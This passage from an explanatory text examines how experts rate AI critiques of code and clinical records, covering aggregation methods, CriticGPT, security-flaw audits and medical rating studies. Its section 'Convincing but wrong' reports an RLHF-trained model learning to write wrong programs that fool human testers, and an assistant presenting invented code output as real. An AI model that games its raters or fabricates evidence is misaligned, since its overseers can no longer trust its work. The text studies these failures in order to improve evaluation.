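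Correction is no substitute for good design. In the conference data, even removing strictness completely would leave most of the disagreement in place.

### Combining side-by-side comparisons

When raters say only which of two critiques is better, the standard choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each critic a strength and assumes that

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

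If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B beats C twice as often as it loses, the model predicts that A will beat C six times as often as it loses, or 86% of the time. A study can therefore rank many critics without comparing every pair. Elo scores, which McAleese and colleagues reported for CriticGPT, express the same kind of strength on the scale used for chess players.

The model needs no correction for strictness, but it assumes that all the critics fit on one line from worst to best. Three raters might rank the critics as follows:

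| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | A | B | C |
| Second rater | B | C | A |
| Third rater | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model would give all three critics the same score and predict a 50% chance of either critic winning each comparison. A study can detect such a case by comparing the model's predictions with the actual results for each pair.

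The model also can't give a finite strength to a critic that wins every comparison, and the strengths don't show whether any critic is good enough to use.

### Why the order of aggregation matters

Ratings often need combining in two directions, across raters and across attributes. Suppose that three raters judge whether a claim is correct, significant and supported by evidence:

| | Correct | Significant | Evidence | Good on all three? |
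|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second rater | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third rater | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If researchers first take a vote on each attribute, the claim passes all three by two votes to one, but if they first determine whether each rater found the claim good overall, it fails by three votes to none. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a court can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether its judges vote on each issue or on the outcome.

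For factual attributes, voting on each attribute first is usually more accurate than voting on the overall verdict. If three raters are each independently right 70% of the time on each of three attributes, their majority is right on any one attribute 78.4% of the time. A claim that is good on all three attributes therefore passes all three votes 0.784³ = 48% of the time. A single rater says yes to all three attributes only 0.7³ = 34% of the time, so a majority vote on the overall verdict finds the claim good only 27% of the time. As more raters are added, the 48% rises towards 100% and the 27% falls towards zero.

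Voting by attribute also lets more bad claims through. A claim that fails on exactly one attribute passes 13% of the time, compared with 6% when each rater gives an overall verdict. A hospital mainly concerned with keeping out bad claims may therefore prefer overall verdicts, even though they reject more good claims.

Overall usefulness is different, because judging it includes deciding how much a false alarm matters. Researchers who want to know whether a typical expert would find a critique useful have to let each expert weigh the attributes before the experts' answers are combined.

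The design of the form can hide the problem. Kim and colleagues' raters stopped rating a claim once they failed it on a question. Under that rule, the third rater in the table would never reach the significance question, and only the first would reach evidence. Correctness would pass by two votes to one, significance would be tied, and evidence would fail on the first rater's vote alone. Each later result comes from fewer raters, and they are the ones who have rated the claim most favourably so far.

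Similar problems arise with numbers. Suppose that one critique makes two claims, both correct, and another makes ten claims, five of them correct. Averaging the two critiques' shares of correct claims gives each critique equal weight and yields 75%, while pooling the claims gives each claim equal weight and yields 58% (7 out of 12). The order in which ratings are combined makes no difference to plain averages if every rater scores everything. It can make a difference when a step involves a vote, a median, a pass mark or unequal numbers of ratings, so researchers should fix the order before they see the results.

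### Adjudication

In *adjudication*, an additional expert decides the cases on which the raters split. This saves time, because nobody re-examines the rest. If two raters are each right 70% of the time and independent, they split on 42% of claims. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time then brings the accuracy of the final verdicts to

0.49 + 0.42 × 0.9 = 86.8%

Using two raters, with an adjudicator to settle disagreements, works better than using five ordinary raters and takes an average of 2.4 ratings per claim. But in 9% of cases both raters are wrong in the same way, and the adjudicator never sees these cases because the raters agree. They make up about two thirds of the remaining errors, and a higher proportion if raters tend to make the same mistakes.

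If an adjudicator had reviewed only disagreements in Kim and colleagues' data, they would have seen the 129 claims on which two scientists split and none of the 743 that both called correct. Mixing in a random sample of agreed cases would show how many errors two agreeing raters let through. Ideally, the adjudicator judges each case before seeing the earlier ratings, and then reads the raters' reasons.

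### Discussion and Delphi rounds

Discussion among raters can correct careless mistakes and gaps in knowledge, but it does little to correct errors that all the raters share, and it can't show that one professional standard is right.

The result also depends on whose view prevails. Suppose again that three independent raters are each right 70% of the time:

| What happens | Agreement between two raters | Final verdicts that are right |
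|---|---|---|
| No discussion, majority vote | 58% | 78.4% |
| Everyone adopts the majority's view | 100% | 78.4% |
| Everyone adopts the most senior rater's view | 100% | 70.0% |
| Anyone who is right convinces the others | 100% | 97.3% |

The raters agree perfectly after all three discussions, but one discussion produces worse verdicts than a simple vote and another produces far better ones. Agreement after a discussion is therefore a very poor indicator of whether the discussion helped.

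*AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024), a study of AI-written paper reviews, proves that raters' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, provided that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The average includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. For this panel, the limit on accuracy is 85% before the discussion and 100% after it. Low agreement proves that some raters are wrong, but raters can also agree and still be wrong.

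The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let raters exchange information without social pressure. Raters score the material separately and anonymously. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the scores, preferably with reasons, and the raters may revise their scores. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the scores stop changing much.

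Anonymity keeps a loud or senior colleague from swaying the panel, but raters can still move their scores towards the middle of the group. The pharmacist gave critique E a 1. If the summary shows her only the median, which was 5, she may assume she was too harsh and raise her score to 4. The mean then rises from 4.6 to 5.2, and the hospital uses a critique that missed a dangerous interaction. If the summary includes her reason, the others might lower their scores to 3, 3, 2 and 3, and the mean falls to 2.4. In both cases, the final scores are within two points of each other.

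Organisers should therefore circulate reasons as well as numbers, and include some reference errors to check whether raters move towards the right answer. They also need to keep the scores from before any discussion, because the Spearman–Brown formula, Dawid–Skene and every estimate of reliability assume that raters judged independently, and raters who have seen each other's scores no longer do.

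### When to report the spread

If critique G's scores of 4, 4, 4, 7 and 7 reflect different professional standards, such as those of two clinical schools, the study should report each group's scores separately. It should also separately report any danger that one rater noticed and the others missed, because readers need to know about it even if the average score is high.

Dawid–Skene is particularly unsuitable here because it assumes that every item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to the 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. The method assigned its chosen label a probability above 99% for 98% of the conversations, although people disagreed about many of them. Across this and a larger set of conversations, it estimated that raters recognised a safe conversation only 50% to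 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli concludes that the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. He concedes that his test counts the spread of opinion as the truth, so it would be unfair to the method if each conversation had one right label.

A small panel can show that experts disagree, but not what share of them hold each view. If two out of five raters give a critique a 7, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such experts who would do so runs from 5% to 85%. With eight out of 20, it runs from 19% to 64%. In Kohli's experiments with AI models trained on people's labels, about ten raters per item were enough for a model to match the overall spread of opinion fairly well, but it took 20 to 50 raters per item for a model to learn which items divide people.

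Few studies of expert critique have the resources for that, but they can publish every rating with an anonymous code for the rater. Pandita and colleagues point out that dataset creators usually combine three to five responses per item into one label before release, which erases the disagreement. Readers can use the separate ratings to check whether the result depends on how they are combined.

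## Critiques of code

Code is easier to check than a discharge letter because a rater can run it. In one of the best-documented studies of how people judge AI critiques, McAleese and colleagues tested OpenAI's CriticGPT on code. The study dates from June 2024, so the critic is long out of date, but raters still face the same difficulties.

### The CriticGPT study

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. CriticGPT read a user's request and ChatGPT's answer, usually in Python, and attached comments to quoted lines of code.

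The raters were contractors who also worked on ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The same pool wrote the human critiques that were compared with CriticGPT's. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique.

The researchers used two sets of faulty programs. In the first, contractors had inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and written descriptions of them. In the second, the bugs were ChatGPT's own, and a contractor had already noticed and described them. For both sets, raters saw the bug's description and compared four critiques side by side without knowing who had written them. They rated each critique's conciseness as well as the attributes already discussed.

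On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 62.8% of the time. The reported 69% confidence interval is 60.5% to 65.1%, so the usual 95% interval would be about 58% to 67%. On the planted bugs, raters preferred the AI critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors lost mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the relevant Python library. They accept that better human reviewers could probably beat the models of the time.

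CriticGPT invented more bugs and made more nitpicks than the contractors did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft often deleted some of its comments, and less often added their own. These joint critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. Raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, but they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the human ones about as often, so overall preference alone would have shown no benefit from adding a person to CriticGPT.

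### Why raters agreed about known bugs

Raters agreed most on whether a critique named the known bug, which was also the easiest question. They had a description of the bug, so they only had to compare two short texts. Judging completeness required searching the whole program again, and judging nitpicks required deciding what matters in a code review.

Agreement on overall preference was also low, except where raters had a reference error. This may be partly because the researchers broke ties at random, so two raters who both found the critiques equally good would agree only half the time. The low agreement also does not apply directly to the 62.8% preference, which came from natural bugs with good descriptions.

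A description of a bug may also raise agreement on overall quality partly because the organisers have told raters what to look for. Raters who have just read about one bug will probably give it a lot of weight, even if the program has a worse one.

Critics that learned only from ratings of unmodified code did much worse than those that also learned from planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the lower agreement among raters made the ratings a poorer guide for training.

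### How planted bugs differ from natural ones

To make the planted bugs hard to find, the contractors ran an AI critic on each one and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once in three tries. This makes the test harder for that critic in particular.

Suppose that half of all bugs are easy for a critic, which catches them in 90% of tries, and half are hard, which it catches in 30%. Its overall rate is 60%. A filter that keeps only the bugs this critic misses at least once in three tries will keep 27% of the easy bugs and 97% of the hard ones. About 78% of the remaining bugs are then hard, and the critic's rate on them all falls to 43%. A second critic that is just as good, but for which different bugs are easy, would still catch about 60%. To compare critics fairly, organisers should therefore filter the bugs with a critic that isn't in the comparison, or not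 filter them at all.

The planted bugs were also more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, which helps to explain its larger lead on them. The selection of natural bugs favoured people, because a contractor had already spotted every one. Neither set contains the natural bugs that people overlook, where a critic would be most useful.

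Training on planted bugs can narrow the range of errors a critic model reports. One version of CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On code with natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

### Real bugs that are not on the list

A critique can also miss the known bug and find a different real one. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, measured how often this happens. They tested an AI critic called CREED on 50 pieces of code, each with a security flaw that its developers had since fixed, and checked the first finding for each:

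| First finding | Number |
|---|---|
| The known flaw | 23 |
| A different, real vulnerability | 14 |
| A false alarm | 13 |

When scored only against the known flaws, CREED was right 46% of the time. The researchers judged that more than half of its apparent false alarms were real flaws, which raises the figure to 74%. They were judging their own tool, which is a reason for some caution, but 11 of the 14 unexpected vulnerabilities have since been patched.

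Counting every finding that isn't on the list of known bugs as a false alarm can reverse a comparison between critics, because the critic that finds more unlisted bugs appears to raise more false alarms. Raters can correct this by judging at least a sample of the unlisted findings. These ratings are harder to make. Ten of the 13 false alarms described a danger that other parts of the program already prevented, so a rater who saw only the criticised function could easily have accepted them.

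Two doctoral students in security independently judged the easier question of whether a finding matched the known flaw, and they agreed on all 50 findings they checked. That fits the CriticGPT result, although most of the cases were probably easy. Only about one in eight findings across all the tools in the study matched a known flaw, so the sample may have contained six or seven matches.

### Checks that don't depend on raters' opinions

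Code allows several checks that other documents don't, but none of them covers everything that raters judge:

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program fails on a particular input | Faults on untested inputs, and whether the failure matters |
| A working exploit | An attacker can trigger the flaw | Whether this could happen in normal use |
| A later fix | Somebody thought a problem worth repairing | Real flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
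| A developer's response to a comment | The developer found it worth acting on | False claims that the developer believed, and everything the critic left out |

Code tests can show whether critiques help people reach the right verdict, which matters more than whether people like them. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, because they had sampled many solutions to get each pair but gave the critic only one attempt at finding the fault. The result still shows that raters can prefer a critic's work on one kind of code and get little help from it on another.

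A working exploit can settle whether a claim is correct, but not whether it is significant. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a case from November 2026 in which Anthropic's scanning service had sent 45 reports of security vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, along with files for reproducing the problems. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and they would probably have accepted more under the old one.

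Larger reviews show the same gap between correctness and significance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Anthropic's model had rated as high or critical severity. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. CriticGPT also sometimes exaggerated how serious a problem was.

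The verdict on a claim therefore depends heavily on who judges it. Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November. This figure includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that rarely runs. A security firm can reproduce a flaw without knowing how people use the program, whereas maintainers have that knowledge but also have to do the repairs. Each finding goes to only one of six firms, so the 94.2% does not measure how often two firms would agree.

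**A later fix** is good evidence that a problem was real, but it takes time. Maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. The company calls patches a more reliable but slower measure than the firms' verdicts. Fixes also don't reliably show where a bug was. Liu and Böhme examined 60 functions that developers had changed to repair a flaw and found that ten did not contain it.

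A fix also gives researchers a control, because they can show the critic the repaired code too. A critic that makes the same complaint about both versions has probably not understood the flaw. CREED explained 39 of the 50 known flaws, and in 33 of those cases the complaint disappeared once the code was repaired. A plainer AI critic in the same study explained 34 flaws, and its complaint disappeared in 26 of those cases.

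### Whether developers act on comments

OpenAI has since replaced CriticGPT with a reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is the company's own figure, but a strength is that it comes from developers doing their normal work, who have to deal with the consequences of their decisions.

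The share of comments that developers act on is hard to convert into a measure of the comments' quality. A developer may ignore a correct comment because a deadline is close, or follow a wrong one because the change is easy. Developers often made the changes with OpenAI's coding assistant, which makes it even easier to accept a comment without thinking about it. They acted on 53% of comments on code written by people and 46% of those on code written by AI. The comments on AI-written code may have been worse, or developers may have cared less about code they hadn't written.

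Trębacz and colleagues also give a formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking any comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A warning about a serious bug is right half the time and saves two hours when it is, so on average it saves 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. A comment about a variable's name is right 95% of the time but saves only five minutes when it is, so reading it loses about six minutes on average (4.75 − 10 − 1) and isn't worthwhile, even though the comment is nearly always right.

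Raters can disagree about how useful a review comment is because they put different numbers into the formula. A study can reduce this disagreement by telling them what kind of project the code belongs to, since a misspelling in a code comment may matter in a public software library but not in somebody's research notebook.

### Recent studies with expert raters

Recent studies of AI code review have used small panels. For *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight expert developers at Ericsson commented in their own words on AI reviews of ten pieces of the company's code. Their opinions were mixed, and they complained of irrelevant or completely wrong reviews and of mistakes about variable types. Free comments like these show what annoys developers, but they don't provide a reliability figure.

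For *LAURA* (2025), four evaluators graded comments without knowing which system had written them. All four graded the same 96 results from each system, then divided the remaining code changes among themselves. Krippendorff's alpha on the shared results was 0.804. If one rater's reliability is about 0.8, dividing the work was sensible. The alpha may be somewhat inflated, because pooling comments from systems of different quality raises it.

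The grades also measured only whether each AI comment matched a reference comment on the same code, which is narrower than quality. Evaluators gave a matching comment a high grade and marked one that raised a different point "Uncertain", even if it was right. The high alpha therefore shows that experts can agree on whether two comments make the same point, but not that they would agree on whether a new point is any good.

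*Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025) used ratings of each comment's readability, accuracy and fit to its category. Two evaluators rated 384 samples between them, and both rated the same 100, which is enough to estimate agreement reasonably well. But these were the last 100 samples for one evaluator and the first 100 for the other. If both worked in order, one was tired and the other was still learning the scale, so the measured agreement may be lower than they could achieve. Choosing the shared samples at random would have avoided this.

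In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), four senior developers cross-checked a tenth of the AI comments so that the researchers could choose an automatic measure for the rest. An error all four shared would therefore affect every score in the study.

### Convincing but wrong

All of these studies assume that raters can recognise a false claim about code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give a reason to doubt this. They asked ten students with Python experience to judge whether programs written by a model before and after RLHF were correct. Each student had ten minutes per program, could run it and write tests, and earned more for right answers.

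After the training, the model's programs were correct only slightly more often, but the students approved them more often. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Nine of the ten students made more errors than before, although they spent slightly longer on each program.

The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward to imitate the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The model learned to produce wrong programs that passed every test the students wrote. Its code also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests.

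Adding raters would have had a limited benefit, because the students agreed with each other partly by making the same mistakes. Two students' judgements correlated at 0.63, but a student's judgement correlated with the truth at only 0.49. At those correlations, the average judgement of even an unlimited number of such students would correlate with the truth at only 0.49 / √0.63, or about 0.62.

The study used a small model, and its student raters judged programs rather than critiques. But CriticGPT also learned from raters' scores, so its training could have rewarded invented bugs that sounded convincing. In one sample critique, it wrote that a short encryption program used a library name that could clash with an outdated, insecure library, and that the program didn't check whether messages had been altered. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of these bugs is invented, but they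 don't say which. A rater who doesn't know the library would find it hard to tell which bugs are real.

An AI system may also invent the evidence for a claim. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which an assistant presented made-up output as the result of running code. Some users noticed this, while others did not challenge it. A rater should therefore run a program before accepting a critique's claim that it crashed.

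It is hard to tell from ordinary ratings how often raters are persuaded in this way. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT look for problems in ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Some of this difference must come from real errors that people had overlooked, and some may come from contractors who believed a false claim. The two percentages also cover different sets of answers, since the 24% includes only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

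Organisers could easily and directly measure how often raters are persuaded by a false critique. They could take a correct critique of a faulty program and show it to raters next to the repaired version, where the claim is false. If a third of the raters still accept it, their approval of other critiques is much less trustworthy.

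## Critiques of clinical records

Raters who doubt a critique of a discharge letter usually can't examine the patient to check it, whereas they can run a program to check a critique of its code. The letter about the man with pneumonia shows why this matters.

Records leave out much of what the clinician saw and heard. All three raters accepted the claim that the letter prescribes a penicillin to a man with a penicillin allergy. But the letter prescribes five *more* days of amoxicillin, so he has presumably already taken the drug in hospital. A doctor may have asked about the allergy, learnt that the reaction was an upset stomach twenty years ago, and not written this down. The claim would then be wrong about the treatment, though still a fair criticism of the letter.

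The outcome is often unknown, and even a known outcome may not show whether a treatment was safe. Most people who take clarithromycin with simvastatin for a few days come to no harm, so the man's good health a month later would not prove that the prescription was safe.

Several courses of action may also be acceptable. A doctor could avoid that interaction by pausing the simvastatin or by choosing another antibiotic. A rater who would have done one may mark down a critique that recommends the other.

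### Seeing the patient or reading the notes

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers who had seen the patients with reviewers who had only read about them. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received AI feedback on it and could then revise it. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians assessed a subset of the plans from the written notes.

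The academic physicians rated the revised plans more highly. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, although the health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and found the feedback helpful.

The two groups of physicians had seen different things, but those at the clinic had also already written their own plan for each patient, and may have marked down reasonable plans that differed from it. Laboratory tests don't have this problem, but their results were mixed too. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they detected. This is good evidence that AI feedback can look more useful from the records than it is in the clinic.

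### Errors that AI systems find in notes

A recording of the consultation supplies some of the missing information. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a consultation. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes, and 618 remained after an importance filter and a panel of two AI models that tried to refute them. Two clinicians then judged samples of the results.

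Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. An error rate for notes therefore means little unless the standard is reported with it. The two clinicians judged different samples, so the audit can't show how often they would have agreed.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports agreement, but for errors that researchers had planted in AI answers to medical questions. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, judged whether each error would change the diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 cases and agreed on 81 (69.2%).

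That is barely better than chance. The reviewers answered "yes" 80.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 68.4% and kappa is only about 0.03. They agreed that most of the errors mattered, but the figures imply that both answered "no" in just five cases, so they hardly agreed on which errors didn't matter.

Raters disagreed partly because the question was unclear for some errors. Disagreement was concentrated in four types of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence, and agreement was 84% without them. For example, an invented study may make a doctor more confident in a treatment without changing which treatment she chooses, so it is unclear whether raters should answer "yes".

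Experts also notice different errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists corrected reports on chest X-rays. Only one radiologist had flagged the problem in 295 (80%) of the 369 corrections to AI-written reports. One radiologist thought a report had a critical error, another thought the same report had a trivial omission, and the third would have changed nothing. If an AI critic had pointed out that critical error, the third radiologist might well have called it a false alarm.

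### Feedback on medical students' logs

At Nagoya University in Japan, medical students on hospital placements, or clerkships, keep a log of what they do and learn, and supervising physicians comment on it each week. Kondo, Donkers and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students’ Clinical Clerkship Logs*, took 161 weekly logs with the supervisors' comments and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write feedback on the same logs. One faculty physician and one medical student, from a pool of ten each, then rated both pieces of feedback on each log from 1 to 5 in five categories:

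| | Mean score, supervisors | Mean score, AI | Weighted kappa, supervisors | Weighted kappa, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance based on criteria | 2.73 | 4.43 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Clear directions for improvement | 2.98 | 4.36 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 3.80 | 4.18 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Prioritisation | 3.37 | 4.05 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Supportive tone | 4.33 | 4.56 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The AI's higher scores are weak evidence that its feedback was better. Its instructions listed the five categories, whereas the supervisors had no instructions about what to write. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters, the AI's advantage was significant only in the first two categories. Blinding also failed, because every rater correctly identified the source of every piece of feedback. The AI's feedback averaged 382 characters and the supervisors' averaged 98, and several raters thought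 that the AI's Japanese read like a translation.

The kappas are more surprising, because the physician and the student agreed fairly well about the supervisors' feedback but barely better than chance about the AI's. This may be because the AI's feedback varied too little in quality for the raters to tell better feedback from worse. The standard deviation of the average score for each log was 1.01 for the supervisors' feedback and only 0.51 for the AI's.

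The published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. The confidence intervals for the mean scores show how much individual scores varied, and kappa is approximately the share of that variance that both raters had in common. Multiplying the two gives the shared variance, and the rest is disagreement:

| | Shared variance, supervisors | Shared variance, AI | Disagreement, supervisors | Disagreement, AI |
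|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance based on criteria | 1.03 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| Clear directions for improvement | 1.22 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| Prioritisation | 0.92 | 0.04 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Supportive tone | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Raters disagreed less about the AI's feedback than about the supervisors' in every category. On criteria-based guidance, they gave the AI's feedback exactly the same score 44% of the time, compared with 31% for the supervisors'. Kappa is low for the AI's feedback because its scores had almost no shared variance. If the shared variance had been as large as for the supervisors' feedback, and disagreement had stayed the same, the AI's kappas would have been between 0.41 and 0.63.

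A narrow range of scores is therefore enough to explain the low kappas, but it may not be the only reason. Scores near the top of a scale leave little room for disagreement, and little shared variance could also mean that the two raters noticed different strengths and weaknesses. The scores for the AI's prioritisation varied almost as much as those for the supervisors' tone (variances of about 1.0 and 1.2), but kappa was 0.04 for prioritisation and 0.37 for tone.

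The raters' different expertise could explain this pattern. One faculty physician noticed that the AI had left two wrong medical terms uncorrected, which a student could easily miss. A student might also rate feedback highly for being clearly organised, while a physician considers whether it picked out what matters clinically. Testing this explanation would have required two physicians to rate some of the same feedback.

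The AI knew only what the students had written in their logs, and one rater had the impression that it treated days without an entry as days without practice. Supervisors could also draw on what they had seen on the ward, but the raters had not been there and could not easily check comments based on those observations.

### Disagreement over professional standards

More expertise doesn't always bring agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The replies are not critiques, but judging them requires a similar weighing of risk and usefulness. The psychiatrists discussed the scales and practised together for 90 minutes, then independently rated 360 replies on eight scales from 1 to 5.

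The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for one rater and only from 0.22 to 0.56 for the average of all three. Raters disagreed more on replies about suicidal thoughts than on replies about attention disorders, where a mistake would usually do less harm.

The lowest ICC was for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits and recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that a reply had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

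Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different clinical approaches, not from measurement error. Rater A prioritised avoiding harm, Rater B asked whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help, and Rater C stressed cultural context. This explanation is convincing for boundaries, where one rater gave the same score 332 times, which is unlikely to result from inattention.

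But the wording of the scale probably made the disagreement worse. A score of 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 means the reply states the AI's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends care without a disclaimer fits neither description. If the psychiatrists had rated the disclaimer and the recommendation separately, they could probably have agreed on both. The organisers would then only have had to decide whether a disclaimer is necessary.

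The evidence is weaker for the other scales. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so the effect of an approach can't be separated from that psychiatrist's personal habits. For the two harm scales, the paper's instructions also make 5 the safest score, but its analysis treats high scores as a sign of more harm. If the psychiatrists followed the instructions, C was the strictest about boundaries and the most lenient about harm, which doesn't fit the paper's description of C as demanding throughout. A better test would be to recruit several psychiatrists of each approach and check whether those who share an approach agree more with each other than with the rest.

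### Whether to average across standards

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that no expert holds. If A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which on this scale describes a partial disclaimer, though neither psychiatrist thinks the reply has one. Jafari and colleagues regard averaging as a policy choice because it determines which mistakes a system will make, even though no one has openly decided this. Longer training might only teach experts to conform, and adjudication would force one of them to give up a defensible position. They would rather ask experts to state their approach before rating, and keep the ratings from each approach separate.

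The case for averaging is that the alternatives are policy choices too. Relying on one psychiatrist gives that person's approach all the weight, and reporting three separate scores leaves the hospital to weigh them. An average gives each rater a known weight and reduces the effect of the slips that raters on any panel make. It is also the right measure if the hospital wants to know how psychiatrists in general would rate a system. Given the study's overall ICC of 0.27 for one rater, averaging the ratings of about 11 psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.8.

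Averaging distorts rankings less, because C gives nearly every reply a 2 and so hardly affects their order. To compare critics, it therefore makes sense to average the ratings and then check whether the same critic ranks first under each approach. If critiques have to reach a pass mark, the hospital should choose the standard first, because the average could pass or fail a critique for reasons that no rater would accept.

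### AI Consult

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by asking whether critiques improve care. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a safety-critical one, along with an explanation and a suggested action.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared visits to clinicians randomly given a tool called AI Consult with visits to colleagues without it. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool graded the records of 5,666 visits. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main seven weeks of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer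 treatment errors.

Two physicians graded 1,387 of the visits. Despite training and model examples, their agreement on whether there was an error was low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Single grades are therefore unreliable, but in a comparison over thousands of visits, random grading errors are more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

A bigger concern is that the graders saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes than those without it, about 600 characters compared with 490. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history taking, where graders can't easily tell whether the clinician didn't ask a question or didn't write down the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from better documentation rather than better care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, also funded the study and helped to analyse it.

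Only 29 of the 108 graders were from Kenya, so their standards may also have differed from local ones. The published figures imply that the graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool.

Korom and colleagues also compared the tool's final signals with the physicians' grades, including signals that the system had recorded but not shown to clinicians:

| Share of visits with an error | Red | Yellow | Green |
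|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

The warnings about diagnosis and treatment were informative, but those about investigations were not. This test of a critic is useful because the physicians never read its critiques, so a confident tone can't persuade them. The test does not show whether each warning identified the right error.

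### Judging critiques by their effects

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult. The trial included 103 clinicians and 9,347 patients in its main analysis, and it shows how much judgements of a critic depend on what researchers measure.

| What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|
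| 1,000 red alerts | Experts rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate |
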